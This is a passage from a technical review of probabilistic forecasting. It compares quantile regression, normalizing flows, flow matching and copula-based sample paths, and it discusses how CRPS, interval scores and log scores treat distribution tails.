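| Boston, calibration error | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.038 |

The forward flow clearly beat the 99 separate quantile models, although both minimize pinball loss. The most likely reason is that its single network shares what it learns across levels. A network that outputs all 99 quantiles would have been a stronger baseline. The two versions of the flow also differ widely on the yacht data, so losses with the same ideal solution can lead to quite different forecasts. With only 77 yachts in the test set, small gaps such as the one between the forward flow and the mixture are weak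 evidence that one method is better.

In a much larger time-series test, Si and colleagues forecast the next 24 hours of electricity use for about 70,000 stretches of hourly data from 321 clients. They kept the same type of recurrent network and compared three outputs: a normal distribution (DeepAR), five quantiles joined by straight lines (MQ-RNN), and a flow built from a monotone network with 20 hidden units.

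| Measure | DeepAR | MQ-RNN | Quantile flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized absolute error | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Root mean squared error | 0.692 | 0.712 | 0.723 |
| Pinball loss | 89.15 | 88.91 | 88.02 |

The flow's pinball loss was 1.0% lower than that of the five quantiles, and its squared error was the highest of the three. The flow had a better CRPS than DeepAR on 32.1% of series, DeepAR was better on 30.3%, and the two models' scores were within 5% of each other on the rest. On these data, the choice between a normal distribution, five quantiles and a flexible flow barely affected accuracy.

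These models make it hard to treat quantile regression and flows as strict opposites. A forward-trained quantile flow is quantile regression at every level, and it also has a density. It differs from an ordinary quantile network in having a continuous function between levels, and from an ordinary flow in its training score. A developer can choose the function and the score independently.

### Flow matching

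Flow matching also trains without computing a likelihood, but forecasters normally get only samples from it. *Sundial*, a family of time-series foundation models (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), uses flow matching to predict the next block of values in a series. The models assume no parametric family for the output and give the user multiple possible futures.

*Deterministic Prediction as Global Velocity* (2026) calls such a forecaster an implicit model because the network learns a velocity instead of a density or a quantile function. In the usual version, the training program pairs an observed outcome y with a normal draw ε, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and computes the point (1 − t)ε + ty on the straight line from ε to y. The network takes this point, the time and the forecast's inputs, and learns to predict the velocity y − ε by minimizing squared error. To make a forecast, the program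 starts from a new normal draw and follows the predicted velocity in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1.

In principle the density is still there. If v is the velocity, then for one variable

log f(y) = log φ(z) − ∫₀¹ (∂v/∂y) dt,

where the integral follows the path from z to y. If the velocity were always 0.693y, for instance, every starting value would double by t = 1 and the density would halve. But this calculation requires tracing the path backward from y and differentiating the network along it, whereas samples are available at once.

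Samples give imprecise estimates of the probability of rare events unless there are many of them. If an event has a true probability of 1%, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of about one percentage point, as large as the probability itself. Reducing the error to a tenth of the probability takes about 10,000 samples, each requiring several runs of the network. For someone who wants the 0.99 quantile, a flow-matching model may therefore be a worse choice than a quantile network that includes that level.

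### Thin tails from smooth maps

Many flows have a limit on how steep the map can be, a property known as Lipschitz continuity, which helps to keep training stable. It also restricts the tails. If the slope of T never exceeds L, then T(z) is at most T(0) + Lz for positive z, and so

P(Y > y) ≤ 1 − Φ((y − T(0))/L) for y > T(0).

The upper tail can be no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation L. Jaini and colleagues prove more generally that a Lipschitz map of a light-tailed variable is always light-tailed. They also trained Real-NVP, a well-known flow, on a heavy-tailed target. On their measure of tail heaviness, the target scored 0.81, while the normal starting variable and the trained flow both scored 0.15.

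This limit does not apply to the cubic map, because its slope grows without bound. It produces a tail that is heavier than exponential but lighter than any Pareto tail. For the company whose monthly losses, in thousands of euros, have the Pareto tail 0.1 · (y/100)^(−5), the slope of the correct map rises from 35 at the 0.9 quantile to 169 at the 0.999 quantile and 990 at a one-in-a-million loss.

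Suppose a flow is exact up to the 0.999 quantile, which is 251, and then continues in a straight line, much as the Bernstein flow does beyond its polynomial. The table shows this flow and another that models the logarithm of the loss and continues in a straight line on that scale.

| Chance of a loss above | True | Straight line | Straight line on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.000098 | 0.000036 | 0.000078 |
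| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00000000000003 | 0.00000014 |

A flow can thus have a density everywhere and still be useless for predicting extreme losses. Its tail is thinner than the exponential tail TabICLv2 attaches to its quantiles, when both are measured on the ordinary scale.

Jaini and colleagues repaired the tails by starting from a Student's t-distribution and learning its degrees of freedom. Hickling and Prangle (2024), in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, object that extreme inputs make neural networks hard to train. They keep the normal start and add a last layer that stretches the tails. For positive z it is

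R(z) = μ + (σ/λ) · [(2(1 − Φ(z)))^(−λ) − 1].

With τ = Φ(z), this is the generalized Pareto formula for extreme quantiles, starting from the median. In their experiments it outperformed earlier methods, especially for heavy tails and many variables. Pasche and Engelke applied the same fix to quantile regression for floods, and it has the same weakness here, since λ depends on a few extreme observations.

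*Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) proposes a fix similar to the logarithmic scale in the table. It replaces each value x with sign(x) log(1 + |x|) before training and reverses this after sampling. This makes a Pareto tail approximately exponential, which is much easier to reach from normal noise. Pachebat tested the method with flow matching on 144 artificial problems with up to 100 variables, and it was the only method without a severe failure in 2,880 runs. A Lipschitz map on the log scale still gives at most a log-normal tail, which eventually falls faster than any Pareto tail, but judging by the table, the error can stay moderate far into the tail.

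### Overfitting and computing cost

Maximum likelihood training favours a steep map from y to z at each training outcome, because steepness there gives a high density. A very flexible flow can therefore place narrow spikes on past observations, as a mixture can. A Bernstein polynomial limits the steepness, since its slope is at most M times the largest difference between neighbouring coefficients. But the scale a(x) has no such limit, so the whole forecast can still shrink around one outcome, as a normal forecast does when its standard deviation approaches zero. Arpogaus and colleagues stopped training early to reduce overfitting.

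Franco and Tedesco (2025), in *Nonparametric estimation of conditional probability distributions using a generative approach*, note that requiring flows to be invertible rules out many network architectures, that naive implementations can be slow, and that simpler flows may need many layers. They instead use a network that turns random inputs into outcomes without having to be invertible, and train it on an approximate likelihood. These drawbacks of flows mainly affect forecasts of several variables. For a single outcome, a flow can need fewer parameters than a fine quantile grid. In the household study, the simpler network had 463,168 parameters with a Bernstein flow and 952,336 with 99 quantiles.

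### Flows and quantile regression on electricity data

Arpogaus and colleagues used half-hourly readings from 3,639 Irish households. They trained on data up to July 2010 and forecast the following months for unseen households. They tested a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each with four types of output: the flow, a normal distribution, a mixture of three normals, or 99 quantiles built from positive steps so that they could not cross. The table gives the average pinball loss over ten training runs, as a percentage of the data's range.

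| Network and training households | Flow | Normal | Mixture | 99 quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 363 | 1.486 | 1.724 | 1.526 | 2.303 |
| Convolutional, 363 | 1.479 | 1.724 | 1.596 | 1.625 |
| Fully connected, 1,091 | 1.428 | 1.642 | 1.449 | 1.393 |
| Convolutional, 1,091 | 1.411 | 1.641 | 1.525 | 1.400 |

With 363 households, the flow scored better, even though only the quantile network was trained on the loss reported in the table. With 1,091 households, quantile regression was 2.5% better than the flow with the fully connected network and about equal with the convolutional one. Arpogaus and colleagues conclude that quantile regression needs more data, and suggest that the flow's smooth polynomial overfits less than quantile regression's 99 separate outputs.

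The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The 363 households supplied well over 100,000 days of readings, and the fully connected quantile network converged in only two of its ten runs, which suggests a training problem as much as a lack of data. The study does show that a flow was easier to train without tuning, and that a flexible shape helps, since the normal distribution did badly everywhere. However, most of the models gave some probability to negative demand.

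The result was the opposite for electricity prices. *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the 24 hourly day-ahead prices in Germany and Luxembourg for every day of 2024. The flow modelled all 24 prices jointly. The quantile method took point forecasts from NHITS, a small neural network, fitted a linear quantile regression for each hour and quantile level, removed crossings by isotonic regression and joined the quantiles with straight lines. The table gives the CRPS in euros per megawatt-hour.

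| Setting | Flow | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest version, default settings | 25.34 | 16.96 |
| Best version after tuning | 24.23 | 16.57 |
| Training on 14 neighbouring price zones and 30 days of local data | 19.97 | 13.60 |

A naive forecast, which used the prices at the same hour on the previous 28 days, scored 19.90 and beat every version of the flow. Lettner and colleagues call this a negative result for that architecture under their training budget. They ran each configuration once and tested only one price zone, but a gap of more than seven euros after tuning is too large to dismiss as noise. The flow also had 3.5 million parameters, against 115,000 for the quantile method, and in the setting with neighbouring zones its training used 10.1 kWh of electricity, against 1.2 kWh.

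This result is not evidence against full densities in general. The original Moirai, which outputs a mixture of distributions, scored 14.22 after fine-tuning on local prices and beat the tuned quantile regression. The flow also differed from the quantile method in its network, its training and its joint treatment of the 24 hours, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of predicting a density instead of quantiles.

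In a follow-up, *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer (2026) show how much the training score matters. They trained a flow on the same prices in three ways, one of which used the energy score, which extends the CRPS to forecasts of several values at once.

| Model and training score | CRPS | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
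| Flow, likelihood | 31.51 | 0.219 |
| Flow, CRPS | 24.87 | 0.145 |
| Flow, energy score | 25.08 | 0.156 |
| Quantile regression, pinball loss | 16.87 | 0.107 |

Training the flow on the CRPS instead of the likelihood reduced its CRPS by 21% and its calibration error by about a third. Compatibility with maximum likelihood, which Arpogaus and colleagues count as an advantage of flows, did not help here. But most of the gap to quantile regression remained, so the training score explains only part of the flow's poor performance.

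Flows have done better when the main difficulty was modelling how prices relate to each other. In *Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasting of Intraday Electricity Prices using Normalizing Flows*, Cramer, Witthaut and colleagues (2022) forecast how far German prices in the four quarters of an hour would depart from the day-ahead price. Departures in neighbouring quarter-hours had correlations between 0.74 and 0.83. The flow followed the price trends more accurately than a Gaussian copula, a Gaussian regression and a selection of past data, and it had the narrowest prediction intervals. The comparison left out quantile regression, which would have needed an additional model to link the four quarter-hours.

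## Forecasting several time steps together

Many questions about the future concern a whole stretch of time. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the example of power grid operators, who need to know how fast a data centre's load will rise, how long it will stay high and how much energy it will use in total. Separate forecasts for each time step cannot answer such questions, even if each one is perfect.

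### Why separate forecasts leave the total open

Suppose the outcomes at two time steps each have a standard normal distribution. The 0.9 quantile of each is 1.28, and adding the two quantiles gives 2.56. If the outcomes are jointly normal with correlation r, their sum has variance 2 + 2r, so its 0.9 quantile is

1.28 · √(2 + 2r).

This equals 2.56 only when r = 1, which means the two outcomes are always the same. It is 1.81 if they are independent and 0 if they offset each other exactly.

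| Quantity | Always equal | Independent | Offset exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 quantile of the sum | 2.56 | 1.81 | 0 |
| 0.9 quantile of the larger outcome | 1.28 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| Chance that at least one exceeds 1.28 | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| Chance that both exceed 1.28 | 10% | 1% | 0% |

If outcomes tend to rise and fall together, assuming independence underestimates the chance of a high total and overestimates the chance of a high maximum. The errors grow with the number of steps. If a machine has a 1% chance of passing its vibration limit in each of the next 24 hours, the chance of at least one breach is 21% under independence. It could be as low as 1% if the same hidden fault would push the machine over the limit in every hour. Assuming independence doesn't affect the mean of the total, which always equals the sum of the separate means.

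The example already uses the exact density at both steps, so better densities would not help. The proof by Perez-Diaz and colleagues covers separate densities as well as separate quantiles, so the forecaster needs a joint model, which can be built from either.

Judging a joint forecast also takes a different score. As *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out, pinball losses and the CRPS for separate steps do not assess the whole dependence between them. The energy score does, by treating each path as a single point in many dimensions:

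ES(F, y) = E‖Y − y‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖,

where y is the observed path, Y and Y′ are independent draws from the forecast, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between two points. With a single time step, this is the CRPS. The variogram score looks more directly at dependence. For each pair of time steps, it takes the square root of the absolute difference between the two observed values and compares it with the average in the forecast.

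### Drawing one step at a time

The oldest remedy uses the fact that any joint density is a product of conditional ones:

f(y₁, …, y_H) = f(y₁) · f(y₂ | y₁) · … · f(y_H | y₁, …, y_{H−1}).

A model can forecast several steps by drawing a value for the first step, adding it to the history as if it had been observed, and forecasting the second step from there, as DeepAR does. A quantile model can do the same if it has a rule for drawing values between its quantiles and beyond the outermost ones.

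The method is slow because 100 paths of 24 steps require up to 2,400 runs of the network. Errors can also accumulate as the network forecasts from its own output. *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (Kan, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared DeepAR with MQCNN, a network that outputs separate quantiles for all steps at once. On electricity data, DeepAR had the lower pinball loss one step ahead (0.027 against 0.042) but the higher loss 20 steps ahead (0.089 against 0.062).

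### Joining separate forecasts with a copula

A copula is a joint CDF for variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1. Sklar's theorem states that every joint CDF can be written as

F(y₁, …, y_H) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_H(y_H)),

where C is a copula and F₁, …, F_H are the separate CDFs. A forecaster can therefore keep the forecasts from a quantile model and add only the dependence.

Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, used a Gaussian copula to generate sample paths. They drew correlated standard normal values z₁, …, z_H, one for each time step, converted each to a quantile level τ = Φ(z), and looked up that step's forecast quantile at that level. The correlation between zᵢ and zⱼ is ρ^|i−j|, where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring values in the series' history.

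Suppose the household's peaks tomorrow and the day after both have the quantile function 4√τ, and ρ is 0.8. If the program draws z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.5, the quantile levels are 0.84 and 0.69, and the simulated peaks are 3.67 and 3.33 kW. Only the z values are normally distributed, and each peak still follows its own forecast distribution.

The network runs only once, no matter how many paths the user wants. On daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, Baron and colleagues produced paths 3.7 times as fast as step-by-step sampling with Chronos-Bolt and 100 times as fast with TimesFM. The copula paths generally had similar or better variogram scores, and often a better CRPS. The CRPS gain grew with the horizon, which is consistent with errors accumulating in step-by-step sampling.

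The Schaake shuffle, a method from weather forecasting, takes the dependence between time steps from past data, without a formula. To build 50 paths, it uses quantiles at 50 evenly spaced levels for each step and 50 stretches of past data. If one stretch has the third-highest of the 50 past values at the first step and the tenth-highest at the second, the matching path gets the third-highest quantile at the first step and the tenth-highest at the second.

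*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of dependence by holding the forecast values at each step fixed and changing only how they are joined into paths. The experiments used three quantile models and 14 data sets. Compared with independent pairing, a Gaussian copula across time improved the variogram score for pairs of time steps by 22%, and the Schaake shuffle improved it by 20%. The energy score improved by only 2.7% and 1.8% respectively, so a forecaster who looked at that score alone could miss most of the difference. Fixing ρ at one high value for every series recovered much of the gain.

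In *PathFM*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared copulas with a network that generates whole paths by flow matching. Their path score combines six measures, including the energy score and the CRPS of the total and the maximum. A score of 0.55 means losses were on average 45% of those from a simple seasonal forecast. The table shows two quantile models with exponential tails.

| Link between time steps | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
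|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.458 | 0.475 |
| Same quantile level at every step | 0.460 | 0.474 |
| Gaussian copula, ρ from history | 0.527 | 0.545 |

The larger version of PathFM, a network built to produce paths, scored 0.546. This was a statistical tie with TimesFM-3 combined with the copula, which is a quantile model with one extra number per series.

Learned dependence still has some value. When Yao and colleagues kept PathFM's values at each step but used the Gaussian copula to pair them across steps, the score fell from 0.552 to 0.532. Pairing them independently lowered it to 0.467. PathFM also clearly outscored TimesFM-3 with the copula, 0.434 to 0.403, when the models were given only 64 past values, too few to estimate ρ well.

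A copula estimated from past data fails if the dependence changes, as when a crisis makes losses persist for longer. The Gaussian copula is also weak at the extremes, because for any ρ below 1, the chance that the second outcome exceeds its τ-quantile, given that the first has exceeded its own, falls to zero as τ approaches 1. Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest a Student's t copula, under which this chance stays above zero. An insurer adding up several days of storm losses would need this copula or a similar one.

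### One map for the whole path

A multivariate flow turns several independent normal draws into a whole path. Its density formula replaces the slope of the map with the determinant of its matrix of slopes, J, which measures how much the map stretches volume:

f(y) = φ(z₁) · … · φ(z_H) / |det J(z)|.

For two steps, take y₁ = z₁ and y₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normals. Both outcomes are then standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8. The path (1, 1) comes from z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.33. Its density is the product of the densities at those two values divided by the determinant of the transformation, or 0.242 × 0.377/0.6 = 0.152. If the outcomes were independent, it would be 0.059. A neural network can replace the linear functions with nonlinear ones, so that a high first value changes the spread or shape of the second as well as its level.

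Determinants take a lot of computation for long paths, so many flows let each outcome depend only on its own draw and earlier draws, as in this example. The determinant is then a product of slopes. Modelling the steps jointly does not guarantee accuracy, as the mixed results on electricity prices showed.

Kan and colleagues extended the quantile function to whole paths. A joint CDF has no ordinary inverse, since many different pairs (y₁, y₂) have the same cumulative probability. Their Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster instead builds on the fact that a one-dimensional quantile function is increasing, which makes it the slope of a convex (upward-curving) function. In several dimensions, they define the quantile function as the gradient of a convex function, where the gradient maps simple random draws to outcomes with the right joint distribution. For a given starting distribution, only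 one such map exists.

For the two correlated outcomes above, the convex function is

G(z) = 0.447(z₁² + z₁z₂ + z₂²),

and its gradient gives y₁ = 0.894z₁ + 0.447z₂ and y₂ = 0.447z₁ + 0.894z₂. This produces the same joint distribution as the previous map but treats the two steps alike. In the forecaster, a neural network with restricted weights represents G, so the map satisfies the multivariate version of the no-crossing rule automatically.

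Kan and colleagues trained the model in two ways. The energy-score version draws paths from the model and compares them with the observed path. The likelihood version learns the reverse map, from outcomes to normal values, and maximizes the density of the observed path. This version is a normalizing flow, and drawing a path from it requires solving a small optimization problem. The table gives the CRPS for the total over the forecast period, averaged over three training runs.

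| Data | MQCNN, separate quantiles | DeepAR | Energy score | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2,324 | 3,060 | 1,724 | 2,333 |
| Traffic | 0.419 | 0.108 | 0.095 | 0.097 |
| M4 daily | 3,090 | 3,186 | 1,752 | 1,786 |
| M4 monthly | 9,197 | 7,337 | 7,366 | 8,235 |
| M4 yearly | 3,754 | 3,749 | 3,649 | 3,784 |

The daily data are the strongest evidence for a joint model. Compared with MQCNN, the energy-score version reduced the average pinball loss for separate steps only from 0.027 to 0.024, but it reduced the CRPS of the total by 43%. The traffic result is less informative, because MQCNN's forecasts for single steps were also very poor there. On yearly data, all four methods were nearly equal. The energy-score version did better than the likelihood version on every data set, though the energy score is also closer to the measure in the table.

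Unlike ordinary quantile regression, however, this approach does not give the quantiles of a single step directly. In the two-step example, setting z₁ to 1.28 and z₂ to 0 gives y₁ = 1.15, which is not the 0.9 quantile of y₁. To get quantiles for one step, the user has to draw many paths and sort their values at that step.

### Forecasting past the model's horizon

Most quantile networks forecast a fixed number of steps in one run, such as 64 for Chronos-Bolt. For a longer forecast, the program has to feed some of the output back as history, but the output has several quantiles for each step where a history has a single value.

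The simplest solution is to feed back the median or the mean. The network then treats the first block as known, so its forecast for the second block starts with almost no uncertainty. Moirai 2.0 instead branches by making nine copies of the history, extending each with the forecast at one of the nine quantile levels, and forecasting the next block from every copy. This gives 81 values per time step, and Liu and colleagues take their deciles as the new forecast. Without that reduction, the number of branches would grow ninefold with every block. The trajectory method, which the first Toto used, draws random values and continues each path separately, often with a hundred or more paths.

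In this example, a random walk adds an independent standard normal change at each step, and a model predicts the exact deciles one step ahead. The table compares the 0.9 quantile from each method.

| Steps ahead | Median fed back | Branching | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.55 | 2.22 |

Branching is better than feeding back the median, but three steps ahead, outcomes exceed its 0.9 quantile 19% of the time instead of 10%. The nine branches leave out everything beyond the outermost deciles, so each round of branching loses some of the spread. Quantiles estimated from trajectories drawn from the full one-step distribution approach the true values as the number of trajectories grows.

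Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same pattern in real data. They forecast 256 steps of product reviews, shop sales, blood glucose and crime reports with Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0, varying how many steps each model forecast per run. They tested each model with both branching and 100 trajectories. Shorter runs gave worse calibration under both methods. All the forecasts were overconfident, and branching was more so than trajectories. With runs of 16 or 32 steps, branching's central intervals, which should have contained half of the outcomes on average, often contained less than 35%. Trajectories were generally better calibrated for the same run length, but took about eleven times as many network runs as branching.

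Adler and colleagues give two reasons why feeding forecasts back causes trouble. Small errors compound, and they compound faster when blocks are short. The trajectory method also draws the steps within a block independently, so the next block starts from an unrealistically jagged history. This second problem should be worse for longer blocks, but longer blocks were better calibrated, so compounding errors probably mattered more. A copula within each block might reduce the jaggedness, but the experiment did not include one.

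TiRex and YingLong are quantile models that can forecast all 256 steps without feeding predictions back in as inputs. They tended to be better calibrated than either method and needed far less computation. Their quantiles describe each step separately, so a user who wants the distribution of a total across steps has to add a copula to them as well.

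## What scores based on a few quantiles miss

Benchmarks report a CRPS even for models that output only nine deciles, although the formula requires a complete CDF. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels, so evaluators approximate it by averaging over the levels they have:

CRPS(F, y) ≈ (2/K) · [ρ_τ₁(y − q₁) + … + ρ_τ_K(y − q_K)],

where q₁, …, q_K are the forecast quantiles at levels τ₁, …, τ_K. If the household's peak is 3 kW, the nine deciles of the correct forecast give 0.28 kW, and the full CRPS is 0.26 kW.

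### How large the error is

Suppose the outcome has a standard normal distribution and the forecaster reports it correctly. The pinball loss at level τ, for outcome y and reported quantile q, is τ(y − q) + max(q − y, 0). When q is the true quantile z, the first term averages −τz and the second averages τz + φ(z), where φ is the normal density. The expected loss is therefore φ(z), which is 0.399 at the median, 0.175 at levels 0.1 and 0.9, and only 0.027 at 0.01 and 0.99.

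Doubling this expected loss and integrating over all levels gives the expected CRPS, 1/√π, or 0.564. Averaging the doubled loss over the nine deciles gives 0.617, which is 9% too high because the deciles leave out the tails, where the loss is small. Each decile represents a strip of levels 0.1 wide, so together they cover levels 0.05 to 0.95. The doubled loss averages 0.614 over that range and 0.113 over the remaining tenth.

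| Quantile levels | Weights | Expected score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 deciles | Equal | 0.617 | +9.4% |
| 9 deciles | Trapezoid | 0.556 | −1.5% |
| 10 levels: 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 | Equal | 0.568 | +0.7% |
| 23 levels, closer together in the tails | Equal | 0.503 | −10.8% |
| 23 levels, closer together in the tails | Trapezoid | 0.563 | −0.3% |
| 99 levels: 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99 | Equal | 0.570 | +1.0% |

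*Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) reports a very good approximation with more than 20 quantiles, but their spacing matters too. The 23 levels in the table, taken from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, add 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99 to an even grid from 0.05 to 0.95, so weighting all levels equally gives the small tail losses too much influence.

*Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) uses trapezoid weights, which weight each level by its distance from its neighbors. The table sets the loss to zero at levels 0 and 1, which suits a good forecast but works poorly when the outcome is far from the forecast. If the outcome is 10, the full CRPS of the standard normal forecast is 9.44, while the deciles give 9.60 with equal weights and 8.64 with trapezoid weights.

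For nine deciles, this trapezoid rule multiplies every score by 0.9, so it cannot change which of two models scores better. The error matters more when someone compares scores from different grids. The same perfect forecast scores 0.617 on the deciles and 0.503 on the Hub's levels, a difference due only to the choice of levels.

Qu and colleagues avoid the grid by using TabICLv2's closed-form formula for the CRPS. The result is exact, but it depends on the interpolation and tail rules as well as the network's quantiles.

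### The same average from intervals

Epidemiologists usually work with prediction intervals instead of separate quantiles. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

IS_α = (u − l) + (2/α) · max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) · max(y − u, 0).

The household's 80% interval runs from 1.26 to 3.79 kW. A peak of 3 kW lies inside it, so the score is the width, 2.53 kW. A peak of 1 kW is 0.265 kW below the interval. With α = 0.2, the penalty is ten times that distance, which brings the score to 5.18 kW.

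The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the median m. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend the form

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) · IS_{α_k}] / (K + ½).

Multiplying an interval score by α/2 gives the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends. For the 3 kW peak, 0.1 × 2.53 = 0.253, the sum of the losses 0.174 at level 0.1 and 0.079 at level 0.9. Half the absolute error is the pinball loss at the median. The WIS therefore equals the equally weighted average from the start of this section. *Efficient Distributional Regression Trees Learning Algorithms for Calibrated Non-Parametric Probabilistic Forecasts* (Duchemin and Obozinski, 2026) trains decision trees on the WIS and notes that it converges to the CRPS as the number of levels grows. With equal weights, this requires the levels to fill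 the range from 0 to 1 evenly.

The Hub's levels do not, and Bracher and colleagues acknowledge that their version emphasizes the tails slightly more than the CRPS does. In practice, the WIS and the CRPS still agreed almost perfectly across 26 models from the 2016–17 season of FluSight, a US flu-forecasting challenge.

The interval form also shows why one forecast beat another. Two of the FluSight models, KCDE and SARIMA, had intervals of similar average width one week ahead, but SARIMA received larger penalties for outcomes outside them. KCDE therefore had the better average score, 0.25 percentage points against SARIMA's 0.35. Its coverage was further from the nominal level, however, since its 80% intervals contained every outcome that season and SARIMA's contained 88%.

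*EpiFlow* (2026) calls the WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) still uses the Hub's 11 intervals and the same weights.

### Same deciles, different tails

Better weights correct the size of the score, but the score still doesn't depend on any part of the forecast that the grid omits. For example, two forecasts with the same nine deciles get the same decile score whatever the outcome.

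The table compares three forecasts of a standard normal outcome. All three are identical between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, which are −1.28 and 1.28. A tenth of the probability lies beyond each of these quantiles. The second forecast puts that tenth in an interval 0.1 wide just beyond the quantile, and the third spreads it over an exponential tail with scale 5.

| Forecast | Decile score | CRPS | Log score |
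|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.617 | 0.564 | 1.42 |
| Squeezed tails | 0.617 | 0.568 | Infinite |
| Stretched tails | 0.617 | 0.602 | 1.71 |

The squeezed forecast gives zero probability to values beyond ±1.38, although a sixth of outcomes fall there. The decile score does not change, and even the full CRPS gets worse by only 0.7%. The expected CRPS rises by the integral of the squared difference between the forecast and true CDFs. That difference is at most 0.084 here, and its square at most 0.007, so the CRPS also barely penalizes much of what the decile score misses about short tails.

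The log score separates all three forecasts, but smaller errors can take a long time to detect. Suppose the Pareto tail is correct for the company whose monthly losses could have either an exponential or a Pareto tail beyond the 0.9 quantile. The exponential forecast's expected log score is then only 0.005 worse than the Pareto forecast's. Scores vary so much from month to month that this difference would take roughly 4,700 months, almost 400 years, to reach two standard errors. A single loss of 400, however, would make the exponential forecast's score for that month 6.7 worse than the Pareto forecast's.

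### The price of the log score

A forecaster who gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs gets a log score of minus infinity, however good their other forecasts are. FluSight's organizers, who asked for probabilities in bins, limited this penalty by truncating the logarithm at −10. Bracher and colleagues point out that this makes the score improper. A team that thinks a bin has a probability below e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000, loses nothing by reporting zero for it and moving the probability to other bins.

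The log score also doesn't measure how close a forecast came to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed. Forecast F has mean 60 and standard deviation 31, forecast G has mean 80 and standard deviation 27, and the outcome is 190.

| Measure | Forecast F | Forecast G |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 9.37 | 9.69 |
| WIS | 103.9 | 87.8 |
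| 95% quantile | 118 | 128 |

F has the better log score because its wider spread leaves slightly more probability at 190. G has the better WIS because its quantiles are generally closer to 190, and a hospital that prepared for G's 95% quantile would have had ten more beds than one that prepared for F's. Bracher and colleagues find distance-sensitive scores more suitable for such decisions, but add that the log score may be better when a single badly misguided forecast has severe consequences. Two FluSight models had fairly accurate central forecasts and comparatively good interval scores, but their tails were too light and their log scores were exceptionally poor.

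Finally, a list of quantiles has no log score unless the evaluator interpolates between the quantiles and assumes a shape for the tails. The Hub's widest interval covers 98%, and its forecasts span more than 50 US states and territories. Even if a model were perfectly calibrated, about one outcome a week would fall outside its outermost quantiles, and the assumed tail would largely determine that outcome's score.

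### Weighting the tail

An evaluator who cares mainly about large losses might score only the months in which they occurred. That would reward a forecaster who predicted disaster every month. A weighted CRPS avoids this problem by attaching the weight to thresholds instead of outcomes:

wCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) · (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

With w(x) = 1 above 200 and 0 below, every month still counts, but only the part of the forecast above 200 affects the score. The weighted score is still proper, but not strictly proper, because two forecasts that differ only below 200 always get the same score.

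Weighting the CRPS removes irrelevant differences without making the relevant ones much easier to detect. If the company's Pareto tail is correct, the exponential forecast puts the chance of a loss above 200 at about a fifth of its true value. Yet its expected weighted score is only 0.1% worse than the correct forecast's, because the CRPS squares differences between probabilities that are already small.

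Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper score can fully solve this problem. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail. A forecaster reports the mixture

λF + (1 − λ)G.

For any positive λ, the mixture's tail eventually behaves like F's, because G's tail shrinks faster. But as λ approaches zero, the mixture's expected score approaches G's. So for any ε > 0, some forecast has the wrong kind of tail and an expected score within ε of the best possible. The proof requires expected scores to be finite and the set of allowed forecasts to include such mixtures.

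Suppose the company's true tail is exponential and a forecaster mixes in the Pareto distribution with weight λ = 0.001. The mixture's density is at least 0.999 times the true density everywhere, so its log score is never worse than the true distribution's by more than about 0.001. But the mixture puts the probability of a loss above 1,000 at one in a billion, when the true probability is about 3 in 10²¹. It also has the Pareto tail's shape parameter, ξ = 0.2, instead of the true value of 0.

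The theorem covers the log score, the CRPS and weighted versions of the CRPS, so it applies even when the forecast is a complete density. But it concerns the limiting behavior of the tail, and Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often need something less extreme, such as a high quantile or the expected shortfall. Scores can assess a high quantile directly, and they can assess the expected shortfall together with the quantile where it starts. In the example, mixing in the Pareto distribution changes the 0.999 quantile, which is 192, by less than 0.1.

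### What evaluators ask for

Competitions and benchmarks choose different compromises between detail and convenience.

| Evaluator | Forecast scored | Outermost levels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 9 quantiles | 0.1 and 0.9 | Pinball loss |
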